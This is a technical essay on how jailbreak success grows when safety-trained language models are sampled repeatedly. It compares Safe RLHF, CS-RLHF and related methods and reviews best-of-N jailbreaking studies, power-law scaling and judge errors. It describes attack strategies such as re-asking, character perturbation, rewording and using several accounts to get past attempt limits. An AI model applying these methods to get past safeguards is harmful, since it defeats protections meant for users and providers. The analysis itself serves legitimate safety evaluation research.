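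Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that an expected cost "captures only a single statistic of the cost distribution". That is true, but the whole distribution wouldn't distinguish the models in this example either. Across all requests, 1% of each model's responses are harmful and 99% are harmless, so their cost distributions are identical. The models differ only in how the harmful responses are divided among requests, so a developer has to sample responses to individual requests repeatedly to tell the models apart.

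The Beta model's slow growth comes from its requests with very small $p$. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with $N$. But requests with larger $p$ tend to succeed early, so the remaining ones increasingly have very small $p$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of requests with no success shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$ for large $N$. Here $b=0.1$, so ten times as many attempts reduce that share by only about a fifth.

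No request in the Beta model has a $p$ of exactly zero, so ASR@N approaches 100% as $N$ grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* also covers the case where some requests can never succeed, perhaps because of a hard refusal or a safety filter. ASR@N then levels off at the share of requests that can succeed. If harm is impossible for 90% of requests, ASR@N can never exceed 10%.

The exact solution of the Safe RLHF problem at $\beta=0.1$ would look much like the concentrated model, but actual training stops short of it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides some evidence about which of the three models a real one most resembles. It did not test Safe RLHF's constraint, but it shows how refusals vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each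 response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with none of the self-harm requests. It is therefore unlikely that $p$ is the same for every request. The stable requests could still have a nonzero $p$, since a request with a $p$ of 1% would produce 20 harmless responses in a row 82% of the time.

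Larsen also found the lowest average compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, where the labels were least stable. Someone choosing a temperature by lowest average compliance would therefore have picked the one with the most variation between attempts. Larsen suggests that some responses at temperature 1 were too incoherent to comply.

### Average, total and worst cost

Three quantities can describe the harm in $N$ responses: the average cost per response, the total expected cost and the expected cost of the worst response. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0, then for 100 responses to one randomly chosen request, all three models have an average cost of 0.01 per response and a total expected cost of 1. The expected cost of the worst response is 0.01 for the concentrated model, 0.217 for the Beta model and 0.634 for the even model. These values equal the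 ASR@100 figures because the worst response has a cost of 1 exactly when at least one attempt succeeds.

Signed costs make the total meaningless because refusals offset harmful answers. With costs of 3 and $-3$, the total expected cost of 100 responses is $-294$. The worst-of-100 cost still makes sense. It is $-2.94$ for the concentrated model, $-1.70$ for the Beta model and $+0.80$ for the even model, so the even model's expected worst response is on the unsafe side even though its average is far on the safe side.

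For everyday harms, such as insults or bad advice to many separate users, the total is the right quantity to measure because the damage roughly adds up. A provider can estimate it by multiplying the average harm per response by the number of responses. At a 1% harm rate, a billion responses include about ten million harmful ones, whether they come from a few requests or many. A limit on average cost directly addresses this kind of harm if the cost scores measure damage and users' prompts resemble the training prompts.

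For some other harms, one success is enough. A person who has obtained working instructions for a weapon gains little from a second copy, and the 99 earlier refusals don't reduce the danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes this point about high-stakes risks, where a single failure can be catastrophic. For such harms, the worst of the $N$ responses matters, and the average can be badly misleading.

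Researchers measured the worst of several responses before Safe RLHF existed. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, and the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. For five language models without safety training, that probability was near or above one half even on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt had the same $p$, a per-attempt rate of 2.7% would give a probability of about one half. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) lists both measures alongside the fraction of responses that are toxic, which corresponds to the average harm rate.

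ASR@N describes an attacker who wants an answer to a particular request. An attacker who would accept *any* harmful answer can instead try a new, randomly chosen request each time. Each attempt then succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ regardless of how $p$ varies. For all three models, that is 63.4% after 100 attempts. So although the concentrated model never answers 99% of requests harmfully, its provider is just as likely to see a harmful response somewhere. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one such response across many queries the *aggregate risk*. They point out that a small evaluation can miss it even when the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, because deployment involves many more queries.

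### When attempts are not independent random draws

The formula for ASR@N requires independent attempts, a fixed $p$ for each request and random decoding. Each of these can fail.

Greedy decoding gives one fixed response per prompt, so every $p$ is 0 or 1 and ASR@N equals ASR@1. This would probably make the even model much safer, because a refusal is by far the most likely response to each request. It would not help the concentrated model, and it could make things worse for a request whose most probable continuation is harmful, because the model would then give a harmful response every time. Changing the temperature can also change the average harm rate. Dai and colleagues trained on samples at temperature 1.2, so their constraint doesn't apply directly to other decoding settings, even on the training prompts.

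Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sampled 1,000 responses to one harmless prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 responses were identical. The 80 texts shared their first 102 tokens, and a refusal usually shows in its opening words, so rounding alone may seldom turn a refusal into an answer. However, Larsen found that labels changed at temperature 0 for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, though part of that was noise in the judge.

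**Correlated attempts.** If a failed attempt makes further failures on the same request more likely than $p$ implies, ASR@N grows more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, all attempts succeed or fail together, so repeating the request does not increase the chance of success. A separate classifier that screens prompts can have this effect, because it classifies an identical prompt the same way every time.

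A defence can stop a larger share of attempts than another and still fail on more requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a defence in which the model judges a request before answering it. The model generates that judgment as text, so its verdict can change between attempts. The team made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed at least once on 12 requests. A separate classifier stopped 95.6% of attempts and failed at least once on 10 requests.

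The bounds help explain how this is possible. At a per-attempt rate of 0.2%, ASR@100 can be anywhere from 0.2% to 18.1%, and SAGE's 12% is in the upper part of that range. At a rate of 4.4%, it can be anywhere from 4.4% to 98.9%, and the classifier's 10% is close to the bottom. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests with a separate, deterministic call, although they did not measure how much delay this adds or how many harmless requests it refuses.

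Variation in $p$ across requests is easy to confuse with correlation between attempts. In the Beta model, attempts at a given request are independent, but a run of failures is evidence that the request is hard. After 100 failures, the expected chance of success on the next attempt falls from 1% to $0.1/110$, or about 0.09%, and the formula already accounts for this drop.

Attempts can also be *negatively* correlated, which helps the attacker. Suppose that for every request, exactly one of 100 wordings works, and it works every time. If an attacker tries all 100 in random order, each attempt taken alone has a 1% chance of success, but one of them is certain to succeed. The bound $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ fails here because it gives only 63.4%. The weaker bound $N\varepsilon$ still holds, because the chance of at least one success never exceeds the sum of the chances for each attempt.

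**A changing or mismeasured $p$.** The harm rate $p$ may change between attempts if the provider updates the model or the attacker learns from refusals. Repeated sampling also compounds the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, and these errors are independent, a perfectly safe model has an apparent ASR@1,000 of 63%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that researchers repeated unchanged requests several times. The success rate was 100% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter language-model judge, and about 42% according to an informal manual review. The researchers leave open how many of the extra successes were real and how many were incoherent responses that got past the judge, but the manual figure suggests that many were real.

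**Limits on attempts.** A provider that allows at most ten attempts per request holds ASR to 9.6% for the even model and 7.0% for the Beta model, but does not change it for the concentrated model. The limit has to be low to reduce ASR much. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, but between 53% and 71% of the successes against Claude and GPT models needed no more than 100. A run with $N=100$ on GPT-4o cost $9, so price was no obstacle either. An attacker with several accounts can get around a limit per account, and a limit per request requires the provider to recognise the same request in different words.

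### Repeating a prompt and varying it

So far $p$ has belonged to a request, but an attacker can phrase the request in many ways, each with its own harm probability. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two kinds of repetition. Let $p_{b,a}$ be the harm probability for request $b$ in variation $a$. An attacker who draws $N$ random variations and samples $M$ responses to each succeeds at a rate of

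$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[1-\Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_{b,a})^M\big]\Big)^N\right].$$

The inner average gives the chance that one random variation fails $M$ times. Raising it to the power $N$ gives the chance that all $N$ variations fail. With $M=1$, this becomes the earlier formula, with each request's $p$ averaged over its variations.

For the same number of attempts, drawing a new random variation each time is at least as effective as repeating one chosen at random, again because of Jensen's inequality. Suppose half of a request's variations succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. A hundred different random variations give a 63.4% chance of at least one success, because each attempt has an average chance of 1%. A hundred samples from a single random variation give 43.4%, because half the time the attacker has chosen a variation that never succeeds.

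Variation also brings back randomness that deterministic decoding removed. Each wording may have one fixed response, but different wordings can have different ones. In Biroli's model of the process,

$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request and $\eta_{b,a}$ is one that depends on the variation. With $\alpha_b=3$ and $\eta_{b,a}=2$, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces $p$ from 0.7% to 0.09%. A variation with $\eta_{b,a}$ near zero gains almost no protection from the lower temperature, and an attacker who keeps drawing variations will eventually find one. This is a fitted model of small open-weight systems, and it cannot describe a prompt that becomes *more* dangerous at low temperature, but it shows why cooling the sampler may not stop someone who changes the wording.

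The two kinds of repetition also differ in what the training constraint covers. If a user repeats a training prompt at the training temperature, the constraint still limits the average harm rate over the training prompt distribution, and the bounds above apply with the training value of $\varepsilon$. Small changes to the wording can produce prompts with zero probability in that distribution. For these prompts, $\varepsilon$ in the bounds must be their own average harm rate, which the training constraint doesn't limit. If the changes raise this rate from 1% to 3%, the upper bound on ASR@100 rises from 63.4% to 95.2%. The changes could also lower the rate, for instance by making the request unintelligible, so a developer has to measure it on the prompts an attacker would use.

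## Jailbreak tests of constrained models with one response per prompt

A team at the New Jersey Institute of Technology compared Safe RLHF with its own method, CS-RLHF, on jailbreak prompts, taking one response per prompt from each model. On 120 prompts that were new to the models, the Safe RLHF model gave 22 safe responses and the CS-RLHF model gave 106. On 200 prompts from the public benchmark *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), Safe RLHF failed 86 times and CS-RLHF failed 17 times.

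Constraining an average does not alone explain the 86 failures, because CS-RLHF also constrains an average and failed only a fifth as often. The experiments in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* are therefore most useful for identifying other causes.

### The new cost model and the fixed penalty

CS-RLHF drops the harmlessness rankings and trains its cost model as a classifier on safe/unsafe labels alone, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The classifier is Llama-2-7B-chat with its last six layers fine-tuned on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs, including many jailbreaks. The cost of a response is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. Annotators labelled a response unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever purpose the user gave.

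CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{\mathcal{J}_C(\theta),\, 0\},$$

where $\mathcal{J}_C$ is the average cost minus the limit. The function $\max\{z,0\}$ is known as ReLU. There is no penalty while the average cost is within the limit. Above the limit, the full weight $\lambda$ applies at once, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier has to climb first. The team used $\lambda=20$.

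The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A model that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so it scores at least 0. A model whose average cost exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ scores less than $R_{\max}-\lambda\epsilon$, which is at most 0 if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The highest-scoring model's average cost therefore cannot exceed the limit by more than $\epsilon$. (If rewards can fall to $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.) With $\lambda=20$ and rewards up to 10, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, or half the cost scale. The theorem bounds only the average cost, and the team writes that its objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)".

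The limit was also generous. The training settings list it as $-0.4$ and $-0.5$, which presumably mean 0.4 and 0.5 under Dai and colleagues' sign convention. Taken literally, a negative limit would keep the penalty on permanently, because the cost is never negative. If fully unsafe responses cost 1 and the rest cost 0, a limit of 0.4 on the average cost allows 40% of responses to be fully unsafe. CS-RLHF did much better than that in most tests, so the limit alone doesn't explain its safety.

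This may be partly because CS-RLHF's training checks the limit on each minibatch, the small group of responses processed together. Suppose a minibatch holds four responses, as the settings suggest, and 20% of all responses are fully unsafe. The overall average is then 0.2, well within a limit of 0.4. But about 18% of minibatches contain at least two unsafe responses, which raises their average to at least 0.5 and triggers the penalty. With minibatches of one, the limit would apply to every response separately. So CS-RLHF's training is probably somewhat stricter than its stated constraint.

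### The prompts and the judges

The measured failure rates depend heavily on the test. The table gives the share of responses that were not safe, except for XSTest, where it gives the share of harmful prompts that the model did not correctly refuse.

| Test | Judge | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 jailbreak prompts from the team's test set | CS-RLHF's cost model | 81.7% | 11.7% |
| 200 JailbreakBench prompts | People | 43.0% | 8.5% |
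| 200 JailbreakBench prompts | WildGuard, an outside classifier | 47.0% | 6.5% |
| Random prompts from the team's evaluation set | People | 36.0% | 6.4% |
| 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, a public test set | People | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The test with the largest gap, 22 versus 106 safe responses, is the least convincing. Safe responses were counted with the same classifier that CS-RLHF's language model was trained to satisfy, while Safe RLHF's was trained to satisfy a different cost model. The prompts also came from the collection that supplied the classifier's training data, most of which one expert had written and labelled.

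The JailbreakBench result is stronger, because people judged the responses and WildGuard found a similar gap. However, the team doesn't report whether its human evaluators knew which model had written each response. Judges also make mistakes, which distort low failure rates most. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges, not including WildGuard, with the majority vote of three experts. The best judge, a prompted Llama-3-70B, wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless examples and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. With those error rates, a true failure rate of 43.0% would appear as 47.2%, but a true rate of 8.5% would appear as 18.6%.

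The 200 prompts probably include 100 benign requests. The team describes them as jailbreak prompts, with 20 in each of ten categories. But Chao and colleagues' dataset has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics, included to detect models that refuse too much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) confirms that each category has ten harmful requests, so a set with 20 prompts per category almost certainly includes the benign ones.

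If so, the overall rates understate how often the models fail on harmful requests. Safe RLHF failed on 12 of the 20 malware prompts and 11 of the 20 fraud prompts. Only ten prompts in each category are harmful, so at least three of those failures were on benign prompts, and at most 83 of Safe RLHF's failures were on the 100 harmful requests. If most of its failures were on harmful requests, which seems likely, its failure rate on them was closer to 80% than to the overall 43%. CS-RLHF's failure rate on harmful requests could be as high as 17%.

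The harmful requests in this dataset are also plain statements of what the user wants. Chao and colleagues keep the attack prompts, which disguise or extend those requests to get past particular models, in a separate repository. The team presumably used the plain versions, since they fit its count of 20 per category. Some of the "jailbreaks" it prints from its own test set are also undisguised requests, although others use fiction or hypotheticals. The 43.0% therefore probably mostly measures how readily Safe RLHF answers direct harmful requests. That reflects poorly on Safe RLHF, but it also means that CS-RLHF's 8.5% may not show how well it resists a determined attacker.

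The team tried gradual persuasion over several turns in five conversations. CS-RLHF failed in two and Safe RLHF in three, but five conversations are too few to distinguish them.

In a small experiment, researchers used best-of-N selection to choose one of ten responses to each of 80 prompts, favoring high reward and low cost. An expert judged 31 of the 80 selected Safe RLHF responses unsafe, compared with 4 for CS-RLHF. If the cost scores were accurate, those 31 prompts produced few or no safe responses in ten samples, which suggests that Safe RLHF's failures were concentrated on particular prompts rather than being occasional unlucky samples.

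### Separating the cost model from the objective

CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the objective, so its lower failure rate could come from either. To separate their effects, the team trained models with all four combinations and tested each on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
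| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

In results converted to counts out of 200, the new objective alone reduced failures from 86 to 65, and the new cost model alone reduced them to 58. The difference between 65 and 58 is too small to show which change matters more. Both changes together reduced failures to 17, compared with the 37 expected if their separate effects added up.

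With only 200 prompts per model, chance could account for much of that extra improvement. But the same experiment on the team's own prompts had a similar pattern. People judged 64.0% of those responses safe with neither change, 70.3% with the new objective, 75.3% with the new cost model and 93.6% with both. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline would give 81.6%. A combined effect also makes sense, because training needs both accurate flags from the cost model and a strong penalty on the flagged responses to do much good.

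A large part of Safe RLHF's failure on these prompts therefore came from its cost model and the way it enforced the limit. A developer could fix much of that failure and still constrain only the average cost. Constraining the average may also have contributed, but these tests can't show how much because all four models do it. Isolating its effect would have required another model with the same cost model and optimiser but a limit on every response.

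The two changes also mix the effects of labels and optimisation with other effects. Unlike Safe RLHF's costs, CS-RLHF's cannot fall below 0, which limits safety compensation, where very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. The gain from the new cost model may therefore come partly from a cost scale that makes the average a better constraint and partly from more accurate labels. Checking the limit on small minibatches may also contribute to the gain from the new objective.

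Dai and colleagues had found almost the opposite about cost models. When they used a safety classifier's raw scores as costs, harmlessness improved much less than with their combination of rankings and labels. Fixed penalty weights also did worse, but their penalty had no ReLU, so it always applied. They measured success by GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses, whereas the CS-RLHF team counted safe responses. The CS-RLHF team also trained its classifier on a dataset built around jailbreaks. Together, the two papers don't show that classifiers are generally better than rankings.

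It is also unclear how well the team reproduced the original cost model. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the model correctly classified all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, far below what Dai and colleagues reported in any round. A classifier the team trained on the same training data reached 97.0%.

A misplaced boundary between safe and unsafe would produce such a lopsided result, but it can't be the whole explanation. Every Safe RLHF cost that the team reports is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for an answer about passing the time at an airport. This error should have made the Safe RLHF model too cautious, because nearly every response would have looked like a violation, but the model was too compliant.

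### Why 43% and 2.45% are not comparable

The original evaluation of Beaver-v3 found that 2.45% of responses were harmful. The 43.0% figure is nearly 18 times as high, but this ratio doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaks because the prompts, the human judges and the categories of harm were all different.

The models probably differed too. For its four-way comparison, the CS-RLHF team trained its own Safe RLHF model and doesn't describe repeated rounds or red-teaming, so that model may be closer to Beaver-v1 than to Beaver-v3. Measuring the effect of an attack would require giving one model the same requests with and without the attack and using the same judge for both.

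All the models in these comparisons are small, and Safe RLHF's starting point, Alpaca-7B, had little safety training. A newer model may refuse most plain harmful requests before constrained fine-tuning, so the improvement from 57.0% to 91.5% may not carry over to it.

The team compared CS-RLHF with larger commercial models on 40 jailbreak prompts. CS-RLHF gave twice as many safe responses as GPT-5, but this result may depend heavily on how safety was defined. If any potentially useful information makes a response unsafe, a small model can pass by dodging the question, while a capable model fails for helping a novelist with a realistic crime scene.

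### Safety through refusal

A model that refuses everything would score 100% on every test of harmful requests. Developers can move a model in that direction by raising the penalty weight $\lambda$. When the team raised $\lambda$ from 20 to 30, CS-RLHF's cost model rated every response safe, including those to jailbreaks, but many responses became much less helpful. With $\lambda$ varying between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks stayed unsafe. The team chose 20 as a compromise after trying several values, so the good results partly depend on that tuning.

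At the chosen weight, CS-RLHF shows little sign of refusing more harmless requests than Safe RLHF. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about "killing" time. Humans judged that Safe RLHF handled 221 of them correctly and CS-RLHF 225. This is the best evidence that the gain in safety did not come simply from more refusals, although XSTest covers only one kind of harmless prompt.

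The "safe and helpful" scores on JailbreakBench are harder to interpret. CS-RLHF scored 85.5%, or 171 of 200 responses. If 100 of the prompts were harmful, at least 71 responses to harmful requests counted as both safe and helpful, so the evaluators must have given credit for polite refusals or harmless alternatives. That is a reasonable way to grade refusals, but it means a high score doesn't show that the model answered the benign prompts well. Safe responses can also be false. In one that the team presents as a success, CS-RLHF claims that a common financial crime is impossible because it is illegal.

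### Other constrained models

The team also compared CS-RLHF with SACPO, a 2024 method that approaches the constrained problem in separate steps and uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning. On 1,172 prompts, which included jailbreaks, people preferred CS-RLHF's response for harmlessness 554 times and SACPO's 509 times, with 109 ties. The two methods gave nearly the same number of safe responses, 919 for CS-RLHF and 922 for SACPO. CS-RLHF had a clear advantage only in helpfulness, where it won 695 comparisons and lost 461.

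So SACPO matched CS-RLHF's safety without its cost model or ReLU penalty, which means a constrained model needs neither to do much better than this Safe RLHF baseline. It is less clear how safe the two models are. The 919 safe responses are 78.4% of the total, but CS-RLHF's cost model had rated 89.8% of CS-RLHF's responses safe on 1,000 prompts from the same pool of about 1,180. The team doesn't explain the difference.

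The human comparisons also look uneven. Evaluators declared a tie on harmlessness for 3% of prompts when comparing CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF, but for 81% when comparing it with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO. Similar models should tie more often, but SACPO was as close to CS-RLHF overall as P-SACPO was and tied with it on only 9% of prompts. The evaluators may have applied different standards in different comparisons.

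Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO, a constrained version of DPO, on BeaverTails prompts without jailbreaks. C-DPO scores existing responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, trains the language model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair, and then adjusts $\lambda$. It repeats these steps several times and keeps the model with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit on average cost.

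With a cost limit of 0, Liu and colleagues identified $\lambda=0.4$ as the best setting. That model had an average cost of $-0.58$ with a spread of 16.70, compared with $-9.47$ and 12.41 at $\lambda=1$. If the spreads are standard deviations and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of responses were unsafe at $\lambda=0.4$ and 22% at $\lambda=1$. The real distributions may differ, but Liu and colleagues confirm that the $\lambda=0.4$ model gave more harmful responses.

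They still preferred it, because its average reward was 4.26 instead of 2.90 and its average cost met the limit. One of the printed examples is a direct request for help with smuggling. The $\lambda=1$ model discussed permits and customs declarations instead, while the model that the constraint selected gave advice on avoiding detection.

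## Experiments that sample the same model many times

Researchers have run repeated-sampling experiments on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. No published study appears to have attacked a Safe RLHF, Beaver, SACPO or RePO model with many samples per request. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* took one response per prompt in its JailbreakBench test, and Peng and colleagues, who introduced RePO, compared models by automated scores and GPT-4's preferences. Such an experiment would be feasible, since Biroli drew 12 million responses from a three-billion-parameter model.

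Experiments on other models are a fair guide to how harm accumulates over repeated attempts on a constrained model, but they don't reliably predict how much harm it would produce. With the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, Safe RLHF is ordinary RLHF with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so its exact solution reweights the reference model's responses in the same way. The formula for ASR@N is also the same for any training method.

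In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), best-of-N jailbreaking with up to 7,200 attempts per request succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama2-7B. Three kinds of additional safety training reduced this to 58%, 22% and 14%. The method that left 58% on Llama2-7B reduced the rate on Gemma2-2B from 82% to 12%. Since the same training can give such different results on two small models, we can't infer the attack's success rate on Beaver-v3 from its rate on GPT-4o.

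### The 2024 experiment

Most later work responds to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues. The models it tested are now at least two years old, so its success rates are out of date, but its method is still in use.

The team took 159 direct requests from HarmBench and randomly changed their characters while keeping them readable. For each request, it sampled responses to up to 10,000 altered versions at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the team read every one it flagged. A response counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

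The attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once with the original wording succeeded on one of 159 requests (0.6%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests for a Llama model protected by circuit breaking, an open-source defence. It worked on images and speech too, with success rates of 25% to 88% after up to 7,200 attempts.

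Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the growth in success well:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ sets the level and $b$ sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, which implies a $b$ of about 0.28. At that value, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$, and the curve passes through about 63% at 1,000 attempts. When ASR is close to 100%, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is nearly equal to $1-\text{ASR}$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. In that range, the law has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from the density of $p$ near zero.

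Many models had similar values of $b$ but very different levels. A fit to the first 1,000 attempts predicted text success rates at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The team had one record per request, normally a run of failures ending in the first success. To estimate ASR at smaller budgets, the researchers drew attempts from that record in random order, which probably overstates success at small $N$. If the first success came on attempt $T$, a random order puts it first with probability $1/T$. For a request with a $p$ of 1%, the average of $1/T$ is about 4.7%. The estimated curve would then start too high and rise too slowly, which is consistent with the team's observation that its forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

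### Asking again without changing the request

A limit on average cost is most relevant to attacks that repeat the original wording, because the prompt could come straight from the training distribution. Three teams have tested this kind of attack. Hughes and colleagues sampled 500 responses per unchanged request as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 100 HarmBench requests. In an experiment published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, using Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, at its default temperature of 0.8.

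The table shows the share of requests with at least one success. The first three figures for unchanged requests are approximate because they come from the improvement factors that Hughes and colleagues report.

| Model | Attempts per request | Unchanged request | Randomly varied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 500 | 2.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 19% | 68% |
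| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | 50% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 52% | 89% |

The teams used different judges and requests, so comparisons along a row are safer than those down a column. Repetition alone produced harmful answers to a substantial share of requests on three of the five models. Changing the wording raised the success rate much more, especially on GPT-4o, where it multiplied the rate by about 22. The training constraint doesn't cover the reworded requests.

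The Llama 2 result also shows that a test with one response per request can miss harm that repeated sampling would find. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled one response to each of the 50 requests, none of their three judges found a success. If $p$ were 0.7% for every request, the same test would find no harm 70% of the time, yet about half of the requests would succeed within 100 attempts.

The 50% success rate comes from the language-model judge. Matching refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and an informal manual review about 42%. The manual review mostly agreed with the language model about which requests had succeeded. Some responses that the other two methods counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. About 40% is probably the best estimate, although it rests on one reviewer's subjective criteria and only 50 requests.

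### The dispute over the power law

Biroli argues that the exponent of the power law isn't fixed. If it were, two numbers would describe a model's resistance at any budget. His main experiments used 400 requests from AdvBench on two Qwen2.5 models, with smaller runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Qwen model without safety training. He varied the prompts by adding random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model. An outside attacker could not do this, but a smaller run that changed characters in the prompts instead gave results of the same form.

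On the two main models, Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of 100 variations of a request, and separately ran 10,000 variations with one response each. The smaller runs on the other three models used 40 variations with 20 or 32 responses each. He then measured how fast the share of requests without a success was falling at each budget. This rate of fall is the *local exponent*,

$$\nu(N) = -\frac{d\log(1-\text{ASR@}N)}{d\log N}.$$

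If that share followed a power law, $\nu$ would be constant. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose steadily under both automated judges:

| Attempts per request | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier as judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests not yet jailbroken to 47% of its previous value if the exponent is 0.33, and to 13% if it is 0.89. The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the first 100 attempts keeps the exponent between 0.13 and 0.28. It therefore predicts that at least 38% of the requests that withstand 100 attempts will also withstand 3,000, while the exponents measured with Granite Guardian imply about 10%. A developer who relied on the power law would underestimate how many requests an attacker could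 jailbreak with thousands of attempts.

The disagreement is about how many requests are extremely hard. A power law requires enough requests at ever smaller values of $p$. In Biroli's model, each request has an average harm probability over its variations, and the logarithm of that probability is normally distributed across requests. Very small values of $p$ are then rarer than under any power law. With enough samples, the number of hard requests left therefore falls faster than a power law, with an exponent that grows roughly in proportion to $\log N$.

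In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that injecting adversarial text into the prompt can change the growth in success from slow polynomial to exponential. Biroli thinks the finite size of a benchmark can also produce such a change. With 400 requests, the share without a success after $N$ attempts is the average of 400 terms of the form $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. Once $N$ is large enough, the term for the hardest request dominates, and that term shrinks exponentially. When he repeated the calculation on random subsets of his requests, the exponential stretch began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

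This explanation fits his own curves well. It could also explain those of Halder and colleagues, because an injection that raises every $p$ would let the hardest request succeed after fewer samples. But Biroli didn't rerun their experiment, so the question is open. His models also had at most nine billion parameters, and he set the noise so that the median harm rate was between 1% and 5%, so the shape of his curves is more informative than their height.

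His fits also show what safety training does to $p$. For the Qwen2.5-7B model without safety training, the typical request had a harm probability of 49% per attempt, and 95% of requests were between about 26% and 91%. For the safety-trained version under the same noise, the typical value was 1.2%, but the same range ran from 0.04% to 39%. So safety training made harm much rarer and also made requests much more unequal. (The judge behind these values flags too much, so the true levels are lower.)

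Hughes and colleagues had also found that the ranking of requests by difficulty was similar for most of their models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the request itself, although the circuit-breaking model had a noticeably different ranking.

### New samples and new wordings

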